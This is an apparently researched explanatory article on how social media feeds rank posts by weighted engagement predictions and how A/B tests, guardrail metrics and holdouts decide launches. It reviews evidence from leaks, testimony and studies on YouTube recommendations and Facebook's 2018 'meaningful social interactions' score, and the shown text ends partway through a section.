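# What builders of social media feeds wish they had measured, and what it means for evaluating chatbots

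## How does a feed rank posts, and how is a change tested?

A social media feed is the list of posts an app shows a user who opens it. Early feeds showed the newest posts first. Facebook was sorting its feed by formula in 2010, Twitter and Instagram followed in 2016, and most large platforms now order posts mainly by a prediction of what each user will respond to. Since about 2018, former employees, leaked files and court cases have revealed much about how the companies built those predictions, what they measured while harmful material spread, and what they did with the results. This evidence is also relevant to evaluating chatbots, because the companies that make them now tune their products on user approval and return visits too. Understanding it requires some knowledge of how a feed works and how a company decides that a change to the feed is an improvement.

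### The ranking score

Companies keep many details of their feeds private, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the general design from company blog posts, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents. Automatic filters first remove material that breaks the rules. A fast, rough model then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 candidates. A slower model scores each candidate, and a final step rearranges the top of the list so that, for instance, one account does not fill the screen.

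The scoring step runs on engagement, meaning countable user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time, messages sent and return visits. Models trained on past behaviour predict how likely this user is to take each action on this post. The ranking score is the number the feed gives each item, usually a weighted sum of those predictions:

score = w1 × P(like) + w2 × P(comment) + w3 × P(share) + ...

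Here P(like) is the predicted chance of a like, and w1 is the number of points a like is worth. The post with the highest score goes first.

Take two invented posts. Post A has a 10% chance of a like from the user and a 1% chance of a comment. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment. If only likes count, at one point each, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.04, so A goes on top. Now let a comment be worth ten likes:

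- Post A: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20
- Post B: 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54

B wins easily, although the user and the predictions are the same as before. In fact any comment weight above 1.5 puts B ahead.

It is realistic for a reply to count ten times as much as a like. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, listed weights that X, formerly Twitter, had just published: 0.5 for a like, about 1 for a repost, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying the post's link. The ratio of reply to like used to be higher. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that in the code Twitter released in March 2023, a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets. One reply was therefore worth 54 likes. Facebook's much-criticised formula of 2018 had the same form with different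 numbers.

Models learn the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights, or at least the procedure that finds them. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes one such procedure, used for Instagram's page of suggested posts. Engineers pick the settings to tune, one goal metric, and limits on how far certain other metrics may fall. A search program then tries combinations of settings on live users, sometimes for more than a month. Choosing weights still takes a good deal of judgement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports no consensus on how to find the weights that best keep users over the long term, because it would take many large, long experiments.

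The weights also change. Twitter had already revised its weights file once when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* examined the 2023 release. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by the commentator Peter Mick, X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 by December 2026 and had increased the penalty for a predicted "not interested" in four steps since August, from 43.2 points to 55.72. Mick read the public code, which may differ from what X runs.

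Feeds use engagement to rank posts for a practical reason, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A company may want revenue or contented users, but a program can't use either goal directly to choose which post to show one person at one moment. It can use clicks and likes, because they provide feedback on every post. Hong, in *What Should be Done About Facebook?*, adds that engagement has a clear link to revenue, while well-being is much harder to measure. Most platforms also give substantial weight to quality scores, such as a prediction that a post is clickbait, and a group of practitioners writing in Lawfare dispute the common assumption that companies pursue engagement even at users' expense.

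### From an idea to a launch

An engineer who wants to raise the comment weight from one to ten will normally run an A/B test first. This experiment gives the changed product to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the old one. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups beyond random noise is an effect of the change. Tests used to help decide on a launch typically run for one to two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

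The team names a goal metric that it hopes to raise, such as comments per user. It should also name guardrail metrics, which the change must not worsen. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule that the music service Spotify uses. In its example, a team tries to increase minutes of music played, with minutes of podcasts as the guardrail, so that music listening does not grow by replacing podcast listening. Spotify's system recommends a launch only if at least one goal metric improves and every guardrail passes. It also checks for crashes, falls in any of the metrics, and signs that the experiment went wrong.

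Companies differ in how strictly they test guardrails. Spotify sets a tolerance in advance, say a 1% fall, and a change passes only if the data rule out a fall of that size or larger. Most companies are less strict when they check a launch that aims only to do no harm, according to *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026). They treat the change as safe if the range of plausible effects includes zero. Suppose that reports of bullying rise by an estimated 3% in a test, give or take four percentage points. The change passes, although the true rise could be 7%. It would pass even more easily in a smaller test, because the margin of error would be wider. Practitioners know about the stricter test but often abandon it because it needs so many users.

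People from the product, engineering and data teams then meet and decide. Schultzberg and colleagues say the reasoning behind these decisions is seldom transparent and often differs from team to team. Some of the judging is now automated. In the system that *AgentX* (2026) describes, an AI agent reads the test results and returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. Severe deterioration on a guardrail blocks the change, and a moderate warning goes to a human reviewer. The threshold for blocking is a red line, a limit set in advance that stops or reverses a launch when crossed. Under any of these rules, a harm that is not on the list of metrics cannot stop a launch.

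A two-week test can also miss slower effects, so companies keep a holdout, a random group of users who go for months without a set of changes, to measure the combined effect of those changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment of this kind, in which a random group got a feed with fewer of the quality terms in its formula. After one month those users were more active than everyone else, with about 0.4% more post views, but after two years they were less active. A team that looked only at the first month would have concluded that the quality terms reduced engagement.

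Even a longer experiment can miss some effects of a ranking change, because the comparison assumes that the changed feed affects only the people who have it. Narayanan points out that if the change makes politicians angrier or newspapers worse, people in the comparison group are exposed to the same politicians and newspapers, so there may be no difference between the groups.

Two further measurements come from outside the engagement logs. Prevalence is the share of content views that go to content breaking the platform's rules. If 5 in every 10,000 views are of such content, prevalence is 0.05%. An experience survey asks a random sample of users what happened to them recently on the product. Meta's version, called TRIPS, asked about the past seven days and covered bullying, nudity and misinformation, among other things. A survey can record harm that prevalence leaves out, because a message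 may hurt someone without breaking a rule.

All these metrics do different jobs, which Cunningham and colleagues sort into four levels:

| Where the metric applies | Usual period | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for the company or a team | Ongoing | Daily users, revenue, prevalence |
| Team goal checked against a holdout | 6–12 months | Change in views, daily users, quality |
| Launch decision | 1–2 weeks | Change in clicks, views, quality |
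| Ranking formula | Every time the feed loads | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

A statement such as "the company maximises engagement" can be true of one row and false of another. For example, an executive may truthfully deny that time spent is a company goal even though launch decisions, two rows down, favour changes that increase it.

### Goodhart's law

Every metric in the table is a proxy for something else. Comments stand in for worthwhile conversations, and return visits for a product worth returning to. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as Chris Wiggins quotes it in a column for the Columbia Data Science Institute.

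This happens in a feed in two ways. The first needs no bad intent. Suppose posts draw comments by being interesting and by starting quarrels. Across ordinary posts, the number of comments may indicate fairly well how interesting a post is. But a feed that picks the few posts with the highest predicted comments will pick many that are exceptionally quarrelsome, and among those top posts the comment count is a poor guide to interest. The second way is that people who write posts learn what gets their posts shown to more people. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer who described deliberately posting divisive items for Fox News because they drew comments.

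Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading or sexualised preview images spread until the company switched to watch time. Watch time then became a target too. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* concludes that any one metric may have a limited useful life, and that a company has to keep checking it against what it is supposed to represent. Companies can do this at least where they can measure the underlying goal. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) re-examined 123 past A/B tests at Netflix and estimated how much each of several rules for deciding which changes to launch would have added to the company's main long-term metric. It found a better short-term stand-in for that metric, which Netflix adopted. To check a stand-in for well-being in the same way, a company would first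 have to measure well-being.

### What the evidence can prove

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from leaked documents and from people who spoke without the companies' permission. Some kinds of source are much stronger evidence than others.

Memoirs and interviews are the best source on what a team thought it was doing, but they are less reliable on dates and numbers. Someone who quit in disagreement knows what happened later, and may remember worrying earlier than they did.

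Leaked files avoid the hindsight problem because they were written at the time. The largest set is the Facebook Papers, internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, provided to Congress and that hundreds of journalists later obtained. But someone chose which files to leak, and others chose which to publish. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) published 37 of the files with redactions and left out two parts of a series on Facebook's main metric as too sensitive. One of the files, a 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", gives one employee's view, and colleagues disagreed with it in the comments. The set also has fewer files from after the first half of 2020, so it is hard to tell what Facebook changed later. A memo also may not state its author's settled opinion. After BuzzFeed published a 2016 memo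 in which the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth called connecting more people "de facto good", he replied that he had not agreed with the memo even when he wrote it.

Sworn testimony is better evidence than an interview on the same point because witnesses can be punished for lying. It still covers only what the witness saw, and careful wording can leave a lot out. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, has denied to Congress that increasing time spent was ever the company's goal. Cameron and colleagues contrast his denial with the company's warnings to investors that lower engagement could seriously harm revenue. The warnings establish a motive but don't prove that anyone set time spent as a target.

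Lawsuits can uncover more than leaks because a court can make a company hand over files that no departing employee ever saw. But the public usually first sees only the extracts the plaintiff chose. In its case against Meta, for example, Massachusetts quoted a 2021 document about an option to hide like counts. In the test it described, 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to turn the option on, and 35% left them hidden when that was the default. These figures are useful evidence about defaults, but the quotation leaves out which users were in the test and what the document went on to recommend.

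Of these sources, only published experiments can establish cause and effect with any confidence. They are rare, and companies control most of the access. In 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which major platforms examined the effects of their own algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that broad outcomes such as well-being seldom change enough for a typical experiment to detect, so an experiment that finds no effect may have missed a real one. Released code shows the general form of the ranking formula, but researchers told Engadget that X's release at the start of 2026 was not transparent enough for them to understand how the platform works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

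These differences matter for deciding whether a company never measured a harm, measured it too late, or measured it and set the result aside. One authentic document that reports a measurement of the harm shows that the company did measure it, but the absence of such a document from a leak is only weak evidence that it didn't. Showing that managers set a result aside also requires evidence that the result reached someone with the power to act, and evidence of what that person decided.

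### The main disclosures, 2018 to 2026

- February 2018: Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, tells the Guardian that watch time was YouTube's priority.
- March 2018: BuzzFeed publishes the Bosworth memo.
- May 2020: The Wall Street Journal reports on Facebook's internal research into division on the site.
- September 2021: The Wall Street Journal begins its Facebook Files series, based on Haugen's documents.
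- October 2021: Haugen testifies before Congress.
- 2022: Gizmodo starts to publish the Facebook Papers themselves.
- March 2023: Twitter releases part of its ranking code.
- July 2023: Academics publish the first experiments run with Meta on Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election.
- October 2023: Massachusetts and dozens of other US states sue Meta, citing internal documents.
- November 2023: Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, testifies to the Senate about harm to teenagers on Instagram.
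- October 2024: Faulty redactions in a Kentucky lawsuit expose internal TikTok research.
- March 2025: Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, publishes the memoir *Careless People*.
- November 2025: Court filings by US school districts make public more of Meta's internal research.
- January 2026: X releases new ranking code.
- 2026: Internal company files come before juries in US trials.
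- August 2026: X publishes the weights in its ranking formula.

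## What do former builders say they should have measured?

Several people who built or ran the large feeds have said publicly what their companies failed to measure. Their complaints cover five things: the value of a post to the person who sees it, harm as users experience it, effects on what people choose to post, effects that take months to appear, and effects on a vulnerable minority. Only some of these people name a measurement that a company could have used. Edwin Chen, who worked at three of the companies, describes one in full. Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations, wanted YouTube to publish a number it kept private. Jack Dorsey, as chief executive of Twitter, asked outsiders to invent a metric. Chris Wetherell, who led the team behind the retweet button, mostly expresses regret.

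### The value of a post

Edwin Chen worked on AI and data science at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, then founded Surge AI, which sells human ratings of data. In *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (early 2022), he listed what he had seen each company's target produce. Optimizing for watch time at YouTube led to videos that were long for the sake of length. Optimizing for engagement at Facebook led to clickbait, and people who searched for restaurants in Houston got Hooters as the top result. Optimizing for favourites and replies at Twitter put toxic posts at the top of the feed. He wrote that the companies put great effort into counting active users but had no dashboards for broader goals such as connecting friends and family.

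Chen's alternative, set out on the Surge AI blog, comes from search engines. A click on a search result may only mean that the results page failed to answer the question, so Google and Bing pay trained people to score how relevant the results are. Chen proposes that a social network have people score its posts against the network's own stated purpose. Suppose Facebook's purpose is to bring people closer to their friends and family. To choose between two ranking formulas, it would show 1,000 raters the top five posts under each and ask how much closer each post made them feel, from 1 (they want to unfriend the person) to 5 (they want to call them). It would then launch the formula with the better score. In a trial, 100 of Surge's raters scored their own feeds, and Facebook got 0.47 on a scale from −2 to +2.

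A company could use this metric for launch decisions and quarterly targets. But very different feeds can have the same average. A feed scores 0.47 if 47 posts in 100 are pretty good (+1) and the rest neutral, or if 67 are pretty good, 23 neutral and 10 horrible (−2). Raters also judge each post as they read it, so their scores can't capture how a year of such posts affects them.

Chen often prefers trained raters to ordinary users. This makes more sense for judging search results than posts from friends, since a stranger can't tell whether a photo of your cousin brings you closer to her. He has good reasons to distrust user surveys. Few people answer them, and on systems he worked on, survey satisfaction rose when engineers deliberately made the recommendations worse. He also has a commercial interest in trained raters, because his company sells that service.

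According to Chen, Facebook's data scientists regularly found that the experiments that did most for the company's engagement target also boosted low-quality content the most. They must therefore have had some measure of quality, so the problem was partly which measures counted in launch decisions.

### Harm and the "health" of conversation

Arturo Béjar's surveys of Instagram users, covered later, are the best-known attempt to measure harm as users experience it. Twitter tried to measure the conversation as a whole. Pixel Envy's *Jack and the Mean Talk* quotes a March 2018 thread in which Dorsey admitted that the company "didn't fully predict or understand the real-world negative consequences" of its service. He listed abuse, troll armies, bots, misinformation and divisive echo chambers, and promised independently vetted metrics for the health of public conversation.

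The idea of measuring conversational health came from Cortico, a non-profit research organisation. *Measuring The Health of Our Public Conversations* (Roy, Yi and Stevens, 2018) proposed four indicators: whether people talk about the same subjects, use the same facts, encounter different opinions, and listen to those opinions. Twitter invited proposals and received more than 230. That July, it announced in *Measuring healthy conversation* that it had chosen two academic teams. One, led by Rebekah Tromble of Leiden University, planned to measure how far users engage with views unlike their own, and to write software that distinguishes rudeness, which can serve a purpose in political argument, from intolerance such as hate speech. The other, led from Oxford by the psychologist Miles Hewstone, planned to scan tweets for positive sentiment, cooperative emotion and complex reasoning, which have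 accompanied falling prejudice in other settings.

Twitter planned real metrics but tied no decisions to them, and its announcement set no unacceptable level for any of them. The Next Web's *Twitter's newly commissioned health studies may be shots in the dark* (2018) argued that Twitter should disclose what, if anything, it could do with the findings. When the journalist Kara Swisher later asked Dorsey what illness he was treating, he said Twitter was still working out what conversational health means, according to the transcript in Luu's *Kara Swisher interview of Jack Dorsey*.

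The project's own researchers then experienced the problem it was meant to study. Times Higher Education's *Threatened scholars* (2019) reported that after the announcement, Tromble and her colleague Patricia Rossini received tens of thousands of hostile tweets, comments and emails, including death and rape threats. An average civility score for all of Twitter would hardly have changed that week, because almost all of the abuse went to two people. Detecting it would have required measuring what individual users receive.

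Tromble's research was going ahead in February 2019, according to the podcast Mass for Shut-ins (2019). Cortico never built its indicators. It decided to develop alternatives to social media instead, according to a note that has been on Roy and colleagues' page since May 2023. The work would now be harder for outsiders, because Twitter has since put a high price on access to its data. About 60% of outside research projects on the platform have stalled, ended or moved to another platform, according to the blog Snurb.

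### What people post, and what happens later

In 2009, Wetherell joined Twitter as a contractor and led the team that built the retweet button. Until then, users had to copy a tweet into a new one and type "RT" and the author's name. Ten years later, in BuzzFeed News' *How the Retweet Ruined the Internet*, he recalled that the team used to talk about earthquakes and other emergencies, where fast sharing does good. He remembered someone asking "What is getting shared?" only two or three times.

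Wetherell realised how serious the problem was in 2014, during Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry. The technologist Andy Baio collected 316,669 Gamergate tweets from 72 hours and found that about 69% were retweets. The campaign clearly relied on the retweet button, but we would also need to know what share of ordinary tweets were retweets to tell whether the button favoured harassment over other talk. When Wetherell raised his worries with a small circle of engineers working in social media, one told him it was nothing they needed to think about.

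Wetherell names no metric, but one of his remedies would require one. He suggests suspending the retweet button for audiences that regularly amplify awful posts, so Twitter would have to count how often the same accounts spread them. Dorsey thought that retweeting with a comment might make people think before they spread something, but Jason Goldman, Twitter's head of product when Wetherell built the button, considered it the biggest problem because people use it to mock others. An A/B test that counted hostile replies could have helped settle this disagreement.

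The button also changed what was worth writing. The blogger Anil Dash told BuzzFeed News that the New York Times doesn't care who retweets it, while a fringe figure notices and gives the person status in return. Greg Linden, who worked on Amazon's recommendations, makes the same point about writers in general in *Book excerpt* (2023). He also quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who co-founded the Integrity Institute, on the cruder method of copying posts. A copy tends to get about the same ranking score as the original, so bad actors can copy a post that has already gone viral and make it go viral again. Allen's remark implies a usable metric, the share of views that go to copied posts. Facebook could have tracked this without judging whether a post was true or kind.

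It is harder to measure how a ranking formula changes original posts, because people write for readers in both groups of an A/B test. A company could change the formula for one whole country and compare what people post there with what they post elsewhere. According to Sarah Frier's book *No Filter*, early Instagram's feed favoured posts that would inspire viewers to post something themselves. Linden cites this as a better choice than Facebook's. But the target is based only on the number of posts, and Linden concedes that it could encourage spam.

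Linden also believes that the posts people click on in anger make them more likely to leave eventually. He gives no figures, but Facebook's two-year holdout on quality terms, described earlier, supports him. The holdout measured only how much people used Facebook, so effects on their mood or beliefs would have needed a separate measure.

### Did YouTube lead viewers to extreme videos?

The best-studied of these claims is Chaslot's. He helped build YouTube's recommendation system and left Google in 2013. According to DW's *Why does YouTube favor extreme videos?* (2019), he argues that the system based its recommendations on watch time and reactions, and that extreme videos kept people watching. He wrote software to record what YouTube recommended. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube recommends alternative facts* (2017) gives some of his early results. After a video on climate change,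 70% of the recommended videos called it a hoax. For a search on whether the earth is flat or round, 90% promoted a flat earth. These figures describe what the site recommended from chosen starting points, but not how many people began there or followed the recommendations.

Chaslot wanted to know how often YouTube recommended each video. The site showed views and likes but not the number of recommendations, MIT Technology Review (2018) reported. In June 2019 YouTube said it could not reproduce most of the findings from AlgoTransparency, his monitoring project. He replied that YouTube could resolve any discrepancy by sharing which videos it recommends, but the company released nothing more, according to The Next Web (2019).

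In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would begin to reduce recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and of harmful misinformation such as phony miracle cures. It said the change would apply to less than 1% of the videos on the site. Tubefilter (2019) reported that Chaslot called it a great victory that would "save thousands". YouTube later claimed that the time people spent watching such videos because of recommendations had fallen sharply. Almost all the strongest outside studies come from after this change, so they are weaker evidence about the system Chaslot worked on.

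The claim has three parts: that YouTube recommended extreme videos, that viewers followed the recommendations to videos they wouldn't otherwise have watched, and that watching them changed viewers' opinions.

Two studies cover the years before the change. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), by Ribeiro and colleagues, traced nearly six million commenters across 349 channels. People who commented on moderately extreme channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones, which the researchers used as a proxy for extreme content. YouTube's recommendations led from the milder channels to alt-right ones, but the researchers found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to the alt-right. Viewers' own tastes could also have led them to alt-right channels, and the study can't separate that from the effect of recommendations.

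*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Videos did not become more extreme during a viewing session, and people who watched far-right videos also read far-right material elsewhere. This is the best evidence against a strong version of Chaslot's claim for the years he described. But the records show only what people watched, so YouTube may still have been offering extreme videos that most viewers ignored.

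Chaslot helped audit the change. In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) trained software to recognise conspiracy videos and simulated YouTube's recommendations from more than a thousand popular channels for a year. Viewers could still reach conspiracy videos, but the videos' share of recommendations fell over the period.

#### Real viewers in 2020

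*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) examines both what YouTube recommended and what people chose. The researchers recruited 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension that recorded the pages they visited and the recommendations on their screens between July and December 2020. The researchers used expert lists to label some channels "extremist", such as the white supremacist David Duke's, and others "alternative", such as Joe Rogan's.

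Most people saw neither kind. Some 15% watched at least one alternative video and 6% an extremist one, and just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. These viewers tended to subscribe to such channels already, and many had expressed strong hostility towards women or Black Americans in a 2018 survey. The researchers then counted "rabbit holes", applying four conditions one after another:

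| Condition added at each step | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

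The experience in the bottom row accounted for a negligible one in 10,000 visits, but 3% of participants had it. If the same share applied to YouTube's roughly 250 million American users, about 7.5 million of them would have had such an experience in less than six months. This estimate is rough because it rests on about 35 participants, most of whom reached alternative videos rather than extremist ones. A company that monitored only the share of views would miss this group.

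The study also found that recommendations depended heavily on what the viewer was already watching. Recommendations on mainstream videos rarely led to alternative or extremist ones, but about 41% of recommendations on extremist videos led to other extremist videos. The researchers treat their count of rabbit holes as a lower bound, partly because they had no data from phones. People susceptible to extremist videos may also have found and subscribed to those channels before 2019, in which case their later visits wouldn't count as rabbit holes.

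#### Automated accounts

Researchers can also use automated accounts that watch videos and record the recommendations. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), by Haroon and colleagues, used 100,000 of them and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content. But an account that has watched only partisan videos may not resemble any real person, and the design can't show what a real viewer would have watched without the recommendations.

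*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment designed to answer that question. It used the viewing histories of 125 real users, most of them consumers of far-right videos. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had chosen, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one took the top suggestion beside the video, one took a random suggestion from the same list, and one took a random suggestion from the homepage.

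The accounts that followed YouTube's suggestions ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had watched. The estimated gap was 0.016 to 0.047 points on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, and it was larger for people with a stronger taste for far-right content. When an account switched from far-right to moderate viewing, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar suggestions after it had watched 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

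This is strong evidence that the 2023 system did not push a typical far-right viewer toward more extreme videos. It is weaker evidence about how those viewers came to watch far-right videos. The histories belong to people who had used YouTube for months or years, so earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that the researchers treated as the viewers' own. The accounts also picked videos by a fixed rule or at random, while a person looking for extreme material could pick the one extreme suggestion on the page. The researchers limit their conclusion to the years after 2019.

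#### Changed opinions

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change people's minds. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments about gun control and the minimum wage with 8,883 people. In three of them, some participants got mostly suggestions that agreed with the video they had just watched, and others got an even mix. The slanted suggestions changed what people chose to watch but had no detectable polarising effect on their political attitudes. In the fourth, the researchers assigned people a series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and this also had little effect on attitudes.

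The researchers made the suggestions more slanted than YouTube's, so the result also has some bearing on the system before 2019. But participants watched for only 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. The claim that YouTube radicalises people is mostly about these two kinds of effects, which are two of the five gaps.

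#### YouTube's defence

YouTube executive Cristos Goodrow defended the site's recommendations on its blog in September 2021. He wrote that they succeed by accurately predicting what people want to watch, and described how they had led his daughter to a favourite video-maker. He also argued that borderline videos get most of their views from links on other platforms. Chen and colleagues found something close to this. In their study, 52% of visits to alternative videos and 47% of visits to extremist ones came from outside YouTube. The share for mainstream news videos was only somewhat lower, at 42%.

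The available evidence doesn't support the idea that YouTube was sending many ordinary viewers to extreme videos after 2019. Whether it did so earlier is still unknown, but YouTube probably has the data to answer much of that question. In December 2019 it reported a 70% fall in the time people spent on borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. To calculate this, it had to identify borderline videos and record how viewers reached them. If it kept the older logs, it could calculate the same watch time for earlier years, along with the share of users affected. Leaving a random group of users on the old recommendations after January 2019 would have given better evidence of their effect, but YouTube would have had to keep showing those users videos it had just decided to recommend less.

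## What did Facebook's 2018 interaction score miss?

In January 2018 Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg said the change would strengthen bonds between friends and family. By the end of the year, staff were warning that the score also rewarded posts that made people angry. Haugen's documents cover the score from the 2017 planning notes to the 2020 fixes, so they show unusually clearly what a company measured when it changed a feed.

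### Choosing the weights

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook all fell during 2017. People had also been writing fewer posts about their own lives for years, and staff feared that users would eventually stop coming, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's investigation for the Wall Street Journal. A Facebook data scientist wrote in 2020 that the company's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that professional video was part of the problem.

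In November 2017 the News Feed team made meaningful interactions its goal and wanted a formula by the end of the year. That left "a little over one month" to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like, according to an internal note from December 2017 that *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, CNN) describes in detail. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write if they got more feedback.

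They settled on these points for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no text added | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different figures for replies to invitations, with 5 points for some and 30 for others. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols. "You people are a disgrace to this country" therefore qualified, just as a message of congratulations could. From a stranger, the insult was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like.

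The survey had found that people cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction, so the formula included closeness. But Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society pointed out to CNN that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Facebook had learned that people valued comments in general, but not whether they would value the comments the new feed would produce.

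Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The documents also show a business motive. Haugen told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill (2021) that Facebook was worried about its supply of posts. It had run "producer-side experiments", in which it showed some people's posts to more users to see whether getting more likes and reshares led those people to post more. Haugen worked on civic misinformation and counter-espionage at Facebook, so her account of the 2018 decision relies mostly on the documents. But the Journal found the same concern in training videos and memos.

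Facebook told CNN that it tested the score three times before launch, at different strengths, on a subset of users. The change succeeded by the company's usual measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. These results gave little evidence of whether the interactions were meaningful. Facebook designed the feed to increase MSI and also used MSI to judge whether the feed had improved, so a feed that started more arguments would have scored well.

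### How the score favoured contentious posts

Suppose a local newspaper posts a recipe and a story about immigration. The recipe gets 100 likes and two significant comments, earning 100 + 2 × 30 = 160 points before any adjustment for closeness. The immigration story gets 20 likes and 40 significant comments, most of them insults between commenters. It earns 20 + 40 × 30 = 1,220 points, more than seven times as many.

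The models learn from these responses and predict that the next person to see the immigration story is also likely to comment, so the story moves up that person's feed. More people see it, some of them join the argument, and the predicted chance of a comment rises again. According to Haugen, hate speech and bullying in the comments counted as meaningful interaction until November 2020.

A component called "downstream MSI" strengthened this effect. It raised a post's score if the models predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank high in your feed because of what your friends' friends were likely to do with it, even if it was of little interest to you. Yet many people in Facebook's own survey had put a low value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

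Publishers could see which of their posts did well and make more like them. In a November 2018 memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a researcher reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation might arise because controversial subjects attract both clicks and hostile comments. Whatever the cause, a publisher that wants traffic will post more of what draws negative comments. Haugen told the committee that Facebook "never set out to prioritise polarising and divisive content", but that doing so was a side effect of its choices.

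### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to a senior Facebook official to complain that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His example was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care, meanwhile, had trouble reaching people. Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, but his complaint was also unflattering to his own company.

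Facebook examined BuzzFeed's posts in the "reward outrage" memo within weeks of BuzzFeed's complaint, and a team of data scientists cited Peretti when they warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Haugen therefore overstated the case when she told the US Senate that Facebook "did nothing" about the complaint, according to the transcript in Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies* (2021). But most of the changes to the formula that might have helped came much later.

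Political parties in Europe made similar complaints, which two Facebook researchers described in an internal report in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some parties told Facebook they had changed their policy positions to suit the feed.

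These are politicians' own explanations for why they became nastier, and it suits them to blame Facebook. For a Washington Post article reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2021), the analytics firm Sotrender checked some of the Polish claims against public posts. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to get many shares, which fits the complaints. But of the two main parties, Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after 2018. Sotrender looked only at official pages, so it could have missed attacks the parties made through other accounts.

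### Why an A/B test misses changes by publishers

A normal A/B test would not have settled the question, because publishers write the same posts for both groups of users.

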